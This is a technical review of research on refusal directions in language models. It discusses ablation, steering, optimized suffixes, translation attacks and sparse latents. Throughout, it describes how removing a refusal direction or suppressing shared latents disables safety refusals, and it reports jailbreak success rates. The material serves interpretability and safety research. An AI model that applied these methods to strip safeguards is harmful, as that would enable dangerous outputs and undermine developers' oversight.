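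The researchers selected each direction by the effect of intervening on it. This is a reasonable way to find a direction that controls refusal, but it doesn't validate the projection as a measure, because no step in this procedure checks whether the projection is higher for prompts that the model is more inclined to refuse.

### Adding and removing the direction

For the main tests, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction while the models answered 100 new harmful requests and added it while they answered 100 new harmless ones. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and the safety score is the share that a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, judges to be safe. In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

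A low refusal score is not the same as a high attack success rate, because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. One altered model corrected the premise when asked for proof that the Earth is flat. Another gave what looks like a recipe for a bath bomb when asked for a bomb tutorial.

The ablation was also fairly specific. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. An ablated Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked to, so the ablation had not blocked the words themselves. These checks make it unlikely that the models stopped refusing because of general damage.

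The results of adding the direction are harder to interpret. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The added direction may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, which then led it to refuse. Or it may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then generated the kind of reason that usually comes with one.

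### What the contrast varies

The fitting data are consistent with all of these explanations, because the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses, and they are worded differently from the harmless ones. The harmful set is mostly requests for help with crimes, while the harmless set includes grammar exercises and a request for a memorial speech. Any split of the difference in means among harm, refusal and wording would fit the data equally well.

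Arditi and colleagues also filtered their validation and test prompts, dropping harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless prompts that it seemed likely to refuse. This gives a cleaner test of an intervention, but it removes the two kinds of prompts that could separate harm from refusal.

Arditi and colleagues' own data give a reason not to read the projection as refusal. They ran the same kinds of prompts through four base models, the versions that exist before developers fine-tune them into chat assistants. A base model continues text and does not refuse harmful requests, yet its activations had a high cosine with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts and a low cosine on harmless ones, much as in the chat model. They suggest that fine-tuning connects an existing representation to refusal.

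The direction may come to represent refusal once later layers use it to produce refusals. If so, a high projection on harmful prompts is not evidence that the direction represents refusal, since the same pattern appears in models that don't refuse.

### Optimized suffixes

The suffix analysis by Arditi and colleagues was the first test of this signal on a jailbreak family, and it was small. They generated 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B Chat, each optimized for one harmful request, and picked one that worked on a wide range of requests. They then appended it to 128 requests that the model normally refuses. The drop in the signal therefore comes from a single suffix that they chose because it worked.

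They also note a conflict with earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who found that suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if suffixes affect refusal but not the recognition of harm.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They appended each suffix to the other 99 requests and recorded whether the model gave a harmful answer. For every combination they computed the "suffix push", which is the request's projection onto the refusal direction without the suffix minus its projection with the suffix. If the projection falls from 5.8 to 2, the push is 3.8. They also measured how far the suffix moved the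 activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

Suffixes that pushed activations further away from the refusal direction succeeded more often on requests they were not made for. Requests that had a lower projection onto that direction before the suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. Movement at right angles to the direction mattered less, and its role varied between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred between them.

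This is better evidence for a measurement than any steering experiment, because the projection and the models' behaviour varied together across prompts without anyone altering the activations. But the direction is again a difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and Ball and colleagues describe it as capturing "the model's internal representation of harmfulness". A suffix that kept the model from noticing the harm would produce the same correlation. All the suffixes also came from one search algorithm, so the study covers variation within only one jailbreak family.

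### Transfer across languages

Translating prompts allows a convergent test in Campbell and Fiske's sense, with languages as the methods. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages. They fitted refusal directions in several languages and tested them on 572 harmful requests in each of the 14 languages.

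Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in every language. Directions fitted on German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and compliance typically rose to around 90% or more. Adding a direction lowered compliance, and adding the English one reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance to zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel at the layer used for fitting.

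This counts against the version of the wording explanation in which the direction only picked up typical English words, since such a direction would be unlikely to work in Thai. But translation preserves a request's topic, genre and harmfulness, so the test cannot separate a refusal direction from a harm direction. The prompts in every language were also translations of the same set, so directions that shared a confound would agree with each other as well.

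The agreement is weakest where translation works as an attack, and the good results come mainly from languages in which the models already refuse. In Yoruba, the three models tested in most detail complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests without intervention. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B lowered its compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%, and directions fitted on Yoruba mostly transferred poorly.

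Wang and colleagues attribute successful translation attacks to poor separation of harmful from harmless prompts. They measure it with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group and is higher for compact, well-separated groups. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B show a problem with this explanation:

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
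|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the best separation and the lowest compliance, but Yoruba has better separation than German and more than twenty times its compliance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to compact groups, which can raise the silhouette score even when the groups are close together. If so, the score is a poor test of their explanation.

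Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating refusal. Within each language, they took the model's average activation on harmful prompts it answered and subtracted the average on harmful prompts it refused. This is the crossed design's contrast between failed and successful attacks, with the sign reversed. When they added this difference to the activations on refused prompts, the models answered between 20% and 100% of them, depending on the model and language. When they subtracted it on answered prompts, the models answered at most 25% of them. Milder requests may be more common among the answered prompts, and some averages must rest on few cases, since Llama answered only 3.8% of the Russian requests. Even so, a direction fitted this way is a better candidate for a refusal signal than the usual one.

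*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) extends the test to 18 languages and three other ways of altering a prompt: translating only the harmful phrase, writing the translation in a different script, and translating back and forth several times. It also controls wording much better, by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same structure and nearly the same length. For example, a letter "inciting violence" toward a group becomes a letter encouraging peace and support.

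They found that one direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in many languages, but less well than in English. The average gap between the two kinds of prompt was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in the other languages for Qwen, 6.1 and 3.8 for Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama. In the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the gap was close to zero. Their procedure for refining the direction also rewarded separation in the other languages, so it favoured directions that transfer.

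Both prompts in a pair are in the same language, so a language that lowered all scores by the same amount would leave the gap unchanged. A shrinking gap means either that the models are less inclined to refuse or that they recognize less of the harm, and Ifebi and colleagues argue that both occur. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, a probe could still recover harmfulness well from the activations, so they conclude that the information is present but does not move the projection past the refusal threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probe's performance fell to near chance in late layers.

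The threshold argument applies one cut-off to all languages, so it assumes the measurement invariance that is in doubt here. Ifebi and colleagues also count every coherent answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, so the 100% success rate against Llama in Yoruba may include answers to requests that the model misunderstood. Wei and colleagues would have labelled such answers "unclear".

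### From control to measurement

A direction can control refusal and still measure it badly. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, x for the inclination to refuse and y for the formality of the prompt. In later layers, only x affects whether the model refuses. If harmful prompts exceed harmless ones by the same amount on both coordinates, the difference in means points along (0.71, 0.71).

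Adding this direction raises x, so the model refuses more. Removing it replaces x with (x − y)/2, which halves the average inclination to refuse if y averages zero. Both interventions succeed even if the projection, 0.71x + 0.71y, mostly measures formality. If x and y are uncorrelated across the scored prompts and have variances of 1 and 9, formality accounts for about 90% of the projection's variance, and the projection's correlation with the inclination to refuse is only 0.32 (1/√10).

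We learn more about natural variation from ablation than from addition, because ablation removes a value that the model produced. The ablation results show that something along the direction helps cause refusal of plain harmful requests, but not that a request scoring 4 is less likely to be refused than one scoring 6.

Adding or subtracting a fixed vector can also put a model into states that no prompt produces. When Arditi and colleagues subtracted the refusal vector, activations on harmless prompts moved far outside their normal range. In Llama-3 8B, the average loss on the model's own ordinary answers rose from 0.195 to 0.441 under subtraction, but only to 0.213 under ablation. Behaviour in such states is weak evidence of what a projection means within the normal range. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that successful addition also doesn't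 establish how many directions govern refusal. Other studies have found several.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directly whether the direction that best detects a concept also steers it best. They start from the difference in means, Δμ, and the covariance matrix Σ of activations within each class, for instance among true answers and among false ones. From these they build a family of directions

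w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they vary. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w points along Δμ. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within a class, since they make the classes harder to tell apart.

For example, let Δμ = (3, 1), with within-class variances of 9 and 1 and no correlation. With λ = 0, dividing each difference by its variance gives (1/3, 1), which points along (1, 3). If the classes are normally distributed, this direction separates them with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for Δμ. The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, so if the model's behaviour responds only to movement along Δμ, a push along the better detector has 60% of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ.

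A fair comparison also has to account for side effects, because any direction can change behaviour if the push is strong enough. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compared the directions at the same small amount of change. If a(λ) is the strength that produces this amount, the simple account above predicts

effect of w(λ) / effect of Δμ ≈ [a(λ) / a(Δμ)] × cos(w(λ), Δμ).

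The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection was best when λ was near the average within-class variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means, Δμ. Steering was strongest when λ was roughly 10 to 300 times the average variance, where the direction is much closer to Δμ. The formula predicted the location of this peak in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ.

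The order of the two peaks held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, but the size of the difference was less stable. In the main experiment, the best detector steered sentiment about as well as Δμ did. When the researchers used the same text format for detection and steering in Gemma, a direction near the best detector steered truthfulness 1.3 times as strongly as Δμ did.

The experiments did not test refusal of harmful requests. The closest case is a third concept, "unknown", which mostly separates questions that a model declines to answer from questions that it gets right. Here the two roles were less distinct. On questions where the models' wrong answers were unstable, steering with Δμ raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 30 percentage points in Qwen, 18 in Gemma and 44 in LLaMA. Steering with the detector raised it by 28, 18 and 32 points. When the models gave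 the same wrong answer consistently, steering raised the share by only 2 to 5 points. The effect of steering therefore depends heavily on how close the model already is to changing its answer.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a sharper split between detection and control in Gemma 2-2B. They asked the model about real and invented places and people, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A difference-in-means direction separated real from invented perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. Another direction did produce refusals but was only a weak detector of invented names. They built that second direction from the model's output weights for words such as "cannot", so it is not the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Still, the result shows that a difference-in-means direction is not always a good way to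 control refusal.

They also found two directions that both detected invented names almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was just 0.11. This may explain why Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions across languages, while Ifebi and colleagues report angles of 40 to 65 degrees between English and other well-resourced languages. Wang and colleagues compared differences in means, whereas Ifebi and colleagues compared sets of probe weights. If very different probes can detect the same thing, large angles between them do not show that the languages represent harm differently.

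The usual refusal direction is a difference in means, so it sits at the end of Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions that tends to suit steering. Its weakness as a detector may not show on plain prompts, where harmful and harmless requests are easy to tell apart. It could matter much more in a pool of jailbreaks, because personas, code and foreign languages add variation among requests that the model is equally inclined to refuse, and a difference in means doesn't correct for that variation. Researchers who want to measure refusal across jailbreak families should therefore fit a direction for that purpose, using refused and answered prompts from every family, rather than assume that the best direction for steering will work.

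## Several refusal directions with a common effect

Arditi and colleagues' procedure keeps only the best candidate direction, so it cannot show how many directions in a model control refusal. If there are several, each gives its own refusal signal, and these signals may rank the same prompts differently.

### Searching for directions by gradient

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of using the difference in means. They started from a random vector and adjusted it so that the model would answer harmful prompts when they ablated the vector, refuse harmless prompts when they added it, and give nearly the same output on harmless prompts whether or not they ablated it.

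The experiments covered models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the new directions jailbroke the models about as often as ablating the difference-in-means direction, with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, compared with 56.7 for the new direction.

The same search can look for a region of directions called a concept cone. The cone is the set of all combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ in which the basis vectors b are at right angles to each other and the weights λ are zero or positive, but not all zero. Every direction in the cone must control refusal. The weights can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction should weaken refusal. With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, so it contains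 (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

To check a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. This happened faster in the smaller Qwen 2.5 models, so larger models seem to support cones with more dimensions. This may be because their activations have more entries: 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. In Gemma 2 2B, the gains stopped at four dimensions.

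A refusal cone does not show that a model has several inclinations to refuse, because a model with only one can also have a cone. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y is above 6, and a harmful prompt has the activation (5, 5), with a sum of 10. Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 5) and ablating (0, 1) leaves (5, 0). Both have a sum of 5, so the model answers. Ablating any direction between these two leaves a sum below 5, and adding any of these directions to a harmless prompt raises its sum. The directions therefore form a two-dimensional refusal cone, but the model has a single inclination to refuse because its refusal depends only on the sum.

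### Why orthogonal directions can interact

Two orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent. Ablating one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers, because they compute their updates from the whole activation. Suppose a prompt's activation has projections of 4 onto v and 1 onto an orthogonal direction r, and the next layer adds half of the projection onto v to the projection onto r, which becomes 3. If we ablate v before that layer, the projection onto r stays at 1.

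Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer l,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after ablating μ, λ),

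and the same equation holds with λ and μ exchanged. Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation at layer l, and the ablation also applies at all earlier layers.

They added a penalty for breaking this rule to their search and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Ablating any of these jailbroke the models more often than ablating a random direction, though each further direction worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Adding a suffix to the prompt, optimized to suppress the first of these directions, jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did.

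The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. They have good evidence that the directions do not act through one another. But in the toy model, too, ablating (1, 0) leaves y unchanged and ablating both coordinates lowers the sum more than ablating one, even though both coordinates feed the same decision. The researchers also trained every direction toward the same target responses, which they generated by intervening with the difference in means. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. And because they did not compare how the directions rank ordinary prompts, their results are much more about controlling refusal than measuring it.

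### Eleven categories of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues fitted a direction for each of 11 categories of request in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The categories come from four benchmarks and differ in the reason for refusing. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that a model cannot properly answer: incomplete requests, indeterminate ones, "unsupported" ones such as transcribing audio, and "humanizing" ones that treat the model as a person.

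Each direction is the average activation on 32 requests the model rightly refused minus the average on 32 harmless requests it answered. Like the usual contrast, this one mixes refusal with whatever makes a request unsuitable.

Refitting a direction in Gemma on different prompts from the same category typically gave a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two versions. Cosines between directions from different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. They averaged 0.71 within the safety group, 0.64 within the other group and 0.42 between the groups. The differences between the categories' directions are therefore much too large to be sampling noise.

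Subject matter does not seem to explain the pattern. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every prompt. Each category covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all 11 categories.

The source of the prompts is a bigger problem. For nine of the directions, the refused requests come from CoCoNot or SorryBench and the harmless ones from WildGuardMix, so these directions also include any difference between the benchmarks. The remaining two, both in the safety group, take refused and harmless prompts from a single benchmark. Their average cosine with the four non-safety directions is 0.18, compared with 0.51 for the other five safety directions. Part of what the nine directions share may therefore be a difference between benchmarks, which Campbell and Fiske would count as an effect of method.

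*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) has a better-controlled design, with 213 matched sets of four prompts that share a template. Each set has one prompt that calls for refusal because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, one that calls for refusal on safety grounds, and a control for each. At every layer, the two refusal prompts were less similar to each other than the two controls were, so the shared template cannot explain what the refusals have in common.

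### Steering and saturation

Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 prompts, split equally into four pools that match the cells of the crossed design. The pools depend on how the unsteered model responded. They counted refusals among the 100 harmful prompts, where "harmful" covers every request the model should decline, and over-refusals among the 100 harmless ones.

In the main comparison, the choice of direction made little difference to how often the models refused. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones when steered along any of the 11 directions. Llama and Qwen gave similar results for most directions, but the direction for incomplete requests had a much weaker effect. In Qwen it produced 50% refusal and 47% over-refusal, close to the 50% expected on the test set without steering. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions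 act as a single control over refusal.

But a model that refuses almost everything cannot show differences between directions. The results for Gemma at lower strengths are a better test:

| Steering strength | Over-refusal, seven safety directions | Over-refusal, four other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–97% |

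At a strength of 30, the two groups do not overlap, so saturation did hide a difference, which seems to be mostly one of potency. At strength 60, the humanizing direction made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for help with crimes had nearly the same effect at strength 30 (98% and 66%). We would expect this if all the directions contain a common component and the non-safety directions contain less of it.

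Gemma refused at least 89% of the harmful prompts at every strength in the table, so these results can't show whether some directions are better at raising refusal of harmful prompts specifically. Under weak steering, at a strength of 1, Llama refused 56% to 60% of harmful prompts with the safety directions and 46% to 55% with the others, while over-refusal was 30% to 34% for all of them. Some directions may therefore be better, but the evidence is weak because the accuracies in the same table do not follow from these rates.

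The baseline is also doubtful. The pools were built so that Gemma should refuse half of the harmless prompts without steering, but it refused only 20% to 29% of them under the weakest steering. Adding a refusal direction should not make a model refuse less, so the labels used to build the pools may not match how the model behaved in this test. Comparisons between directions are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the baseline.

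The directions differ more clearly in how they make the model refuse. When steered along the humanizing direction, Gemma cited the limits of an AI system in all of its refusals in a sample of 25. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said the request was unclear in 76% of refusals. Joad and colleagues also took the prompts used to fit a safety direction, rewrote them as requests on the same subject but beyond the model's abilities, and refitted the direction. Steering with the refitted direction raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings had no such effect.

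### Removing the directions

The differences are larger under ablation. Removing one safety-derived direction cut the refusal rate on SorryBench and WildGuardMix prompts to 15% or less in all three models, but the models still refused 11% to 49% of requests in the four non-safety categories.

The researchers then ablated each category's direction on a common pool of prompts that the model normally refuses. Most directions transferred poorly, stopping between 0% and 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% and 39% in Llama, and 1% and 74% in Qwen. But a direction described as a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core.

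The paper's appendix makes the role of mixing less clear, because these figures are the best results from several recipes. Qwen's 87.1% came from 32 curated prompts from WildGuardMix alone. The figures for Gemma and Llama came from a recipe that draws on all the categories but also selects short questions that the model refuses bluntly. Taking three random prompts from each category gave averages over five draws of 46% in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. Individual draws in Qwen ranged from 17% to 64%.

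Mixing categories is therefore neither necessary nor reliably sufficient, and the choice of prompts matters a lot. Still, one direction can remove most refusals in each model, which is hard to explain without some common component. In Gemma, the best direction removed 97% of the safety refusals but only 41% of the others, so many of the non-safety refusals seem to depend on something else.

Poor transfer does not prove that the mechanisms are separate, because models may have backup refusal features. Joad and colleagues cite *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) as reporting refusal features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones. A model with such features could keep refusing after losing a component it normally uses.

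### Shared and specific sparse latents

Joad and colleagues looked for the common component in Gemma's sparse latents, using autoencoders with 16,384 latents at each of three layers. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of these, whereas two random lists would share about 61. They also report that 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. These counts cannot be right, because at every layer some pairs of lists share fewer than 790.

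A list of 1,000 latents is also so long that a large overlap is almost automatic if few other latents are active at that token position. Agreement among the top 10 latents, which the researchers used for steering, would be more convincing. A shared latent may also have different meanings in different datasets. The language model that annotated the latents labelled one as responding to missing input in the combined data, but to requests for malware and doxxing in the crime data.

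Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) selected latents much more strictly in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took the 10 latents closest to the refusal direction, estimated how much each one affected the model's tendency to refuse, and kept the 20 strongest overall. They did this for each of seven categories of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's set. Suppressing these shared latents produced more harmful answers than suppressing category-specific latents, even when the category-specific latents came from the category being tested.

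Latents for specific harms, such as violence or fraud, seem to activate a shared set that leads to refusal. When Yeo and colleagues reversed the specific latents, the activation of the shared latents fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for a much larger set of random latents.

Yeo and colleagues call the shared latents "refusal" and the specific ones "harm", but their sorting method does not establish these labels, because a latent for harm in general would also appear in all seven categories. They also started with latents close to a single refusal direction, which makes a common set easier to find.

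Single latents can have large effects too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) examined the latents active while Phi-3 Mini refused a single request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. It identified five that mediate refusal and used one for the main tests. Fixing that latent at a high value raised refusal of unsafe prompts on one benchmark from 58% to 96%, but also raised refusal of safe prompts from 6% to 68%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.5% to 35.6%, although the model did not refuse any of the problems. Amplifying a latent for philosophy also lowered accuracy, so the loss seems to come more from amplifying a latent than from refusal itself.

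Alternatively, the common effect may arise late, when the model starts to write. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks one model's refusal direction into latents for hedging, apology and polite or official language. The direction's causal effect comes only from the latent that writes the opening word. Different kinds of refusal could therefore respond to the same intervention simply because they begin in the same way.

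Some interventions on latents are selective. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself in Gemma-2-9B. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25, and ablating latents aligned with one direction mainly reduced the matching kind of refusal, which would not happen if a single mechanism controlled both.

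### A general factor with specific factors

Intelligence tests show this pattern. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, but scores on verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on spatial tests. Psychologists often describe such data with a general factor that affects every test and narrower factors that affect only some.

The cosines from the 11 categories fit this description fairly well. Directions from different categories would have cosines of about 0.95 or more if refusal had only one factor, as two directions from the same category do, and close to zero if the categories had nothing in common. In the simplest model, each direction combines a general part, a group part and a part of its own, in the same proportions for all directions in a group. The average cosine between groups is 0.42, so the general part makes up 42% of a direction's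 squared length. The group part adds 29% for safety directions and about 22% for the others, and most of the rest is specific to the category.

These percentages are rough because the difference between benchmarks probably inflates the general part, and because cosines are not correlations between scores. But the same structure explains why directions with moderate cosines have similar effects under strong steering, and why ablating one category's direction often leaves other refusals in place.

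The general factor is probably strongest among refusals on safety grounds. Tucker and Leon (2026), in *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*, compared refusal directions across knowledge domains and concluded that one direction is universal, so removing it weakens safeguards in every domain. This result is compatible with the 11-category study, because changing the subject of a harmful request does not change the reason for refusing it.

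The factor may not extend to cases where a model declines because it does not know the answer. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* found an average cosine of only 0.049 between the directions for safety refusal and this kind of abstention in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16% but left abstention roughly unchanged (82% before, 88% after). Intervening on abstention, however, may affect safety refusal. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a common abstention direction across three benchmarks and found that suppressing it can break safety refusal, even though the two directions are geometrically distinct. The orthogonal directions in the earlier example show the same one-way interaction.

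It is also unclear whether the general factor is an inclination to refuse. Joad and colleagues fitted another direction using only harmless prompts, by subtracting the average for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. Like the contrasts in the crossed design, this holds harmfulness roughly constant. The new direction had a cosine of about 0.10 with the usual one, although versions of it fitted on different prompts had a cosine of 0.77 with each other. They conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts rather than a generic refusal axis. A refusal signal read from the usual direction could therefore miss almost all needless refusals.

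### Reasons for refusing are not jailbreak families

These categories are all reasons for refusing a request, whereas a jailbreak family is a way of presenting one. The reason for refusing to give weapon instructions is the same whether the request comes in a persona prompt or in program code, and a single persona prompt can be used for requests about weapons, fraud or medical advice. A general factor across reasons therefore doesn't show that a refusal signal measures the same thing across families. Even a perfect result in the 11-category study wouldn't show whether putting requests in code lowers every score by the same amount.

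Yeo and colleagues provide some evidence from attacks that rewrite harmful requests to look harmless. They compared each rewritten request with a version that made the harm explicit again. The shared latents were less active on the rewritten request than on the explicit version, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama when the attack succeeded, but by only 18% and 10% when it failed.

They also trained a probe on the shared latents to separate plain harmful prompts from plain harmless ones, then applied it to successful attacks. It classified 85% of these attacks as harmless in Gemma and 66% in Llama, consistent with the models answering them. It still recognized 88% and 83% of the plain harmful prompts. A probe on the full activations classified only 52% and 3% of the successful attacks as harmless. The shared-latent probe therefore matches the models' behaviour on rewritten requests better than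 the full-activation probe does. But the rewriting may also have softened the requests, and the test covers only one jailbreak family.

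## Whether different attack families share one internal shift

Two studies tested whether different attacks change a model's activations in the same way, and they reached opposite conclusions. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that very different attacks shift activations in similar directions, and that reversing one attack's shift usually stops the others. They concluded that diverse jailbreaks may share an internal mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded that different attacks exploit different features, because probes trained to predict which jailbreak attempts succeed often failed on attacks missing from their training data. In both studies, the results support the conclusion less directly than they appear to.

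### One vector for each attack

Ball and colleagues applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. They took most of the types from *Jailbroken* but left out Base64, a letter-substitution cipher, and attacks that need a system prompt or several turns. For each request, they recorded the activation at the last token of the instruction with the jailbreak and subtracted the activation without it. They averaged these differences over 282 requests to get a jailbreak vector for each type.

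They built vectors only for attacks that worked reasonably well on a given model, which left 12 to 14 attacks per model. These include personas, demands about how the answer must start, style rules, requests hidden among harmless writing tasks, and optimized suffixes. Encoding and translation attacks are almost absent because they rarely worked. The main results are for four chat models that are easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

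Within each model, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine similarity. The average ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across models.

To test whether the vectors also have similar effects, the researchers took 20 successful prompts for each attack, so the success rate without intervention was 100%. They then subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token position. They gave all the vectors the same length and included a random vector for comparison. The last column of the table shows results for a variation that removes part of each vector.

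| Model | Success after subtracting a jailbreak vector, range across vectors | Average | Success after subtracting a random vector | Average after taking the harmfulness direction out of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 2% | 66% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 2% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–1% | 0.1% | 61% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 5% | 71% | 7% |

The vectors also transferred between attacks with very different wording. Subtracting the vector from the optimized suffixes, which look like gibberish, cut the average success rate across all attacks to zero in each of the three models where the researchers tested it. When they instead added the vectors to plain harmful requests, the models answered 27% to 93% of the requests, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. Subtraction also worked on three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak, although those results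 come from only 37 to 50 prompts per model.

The random vector is a weak control because it often damaged the output. It reduced one attack's success rate on Vicuna 13B to zero because the model produced only a line break. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors also had side effects. It lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna models and MPT, and by 16 points in Qwen, which showed the most impressive transfer. A vector that made a model refuse everything would also reduce attack success to zero. Testing harmless requests in the same wrappers would show whether that is happening.

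### The shared baseline

All the vectors for a given model have the same baseline, the average activation on plain harmful requests. This alone can make them look similar. Let p be that average and let a and b be the averages for two attacks, all measured from a common centre. If the three are at right angles and have length 1, then

(a − p) · (b − p) = p · p = 1, while a − p and b − p each have length √2,

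so the cosine between the vectors is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

The three averages form the corners of an equilateral triangle, so the two vectors, which are the sides that meet at p, are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5. Right angles are a natural assumption for unrelated attacks because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The expected cosine is higher if plain requests lie further from the centre than the attacks do. For example, it is 2/3 if p has a squared length of 2 and a and b each have a squared length of 1. Average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66 are therefore about what we would expect from attacks that have nothing in common.

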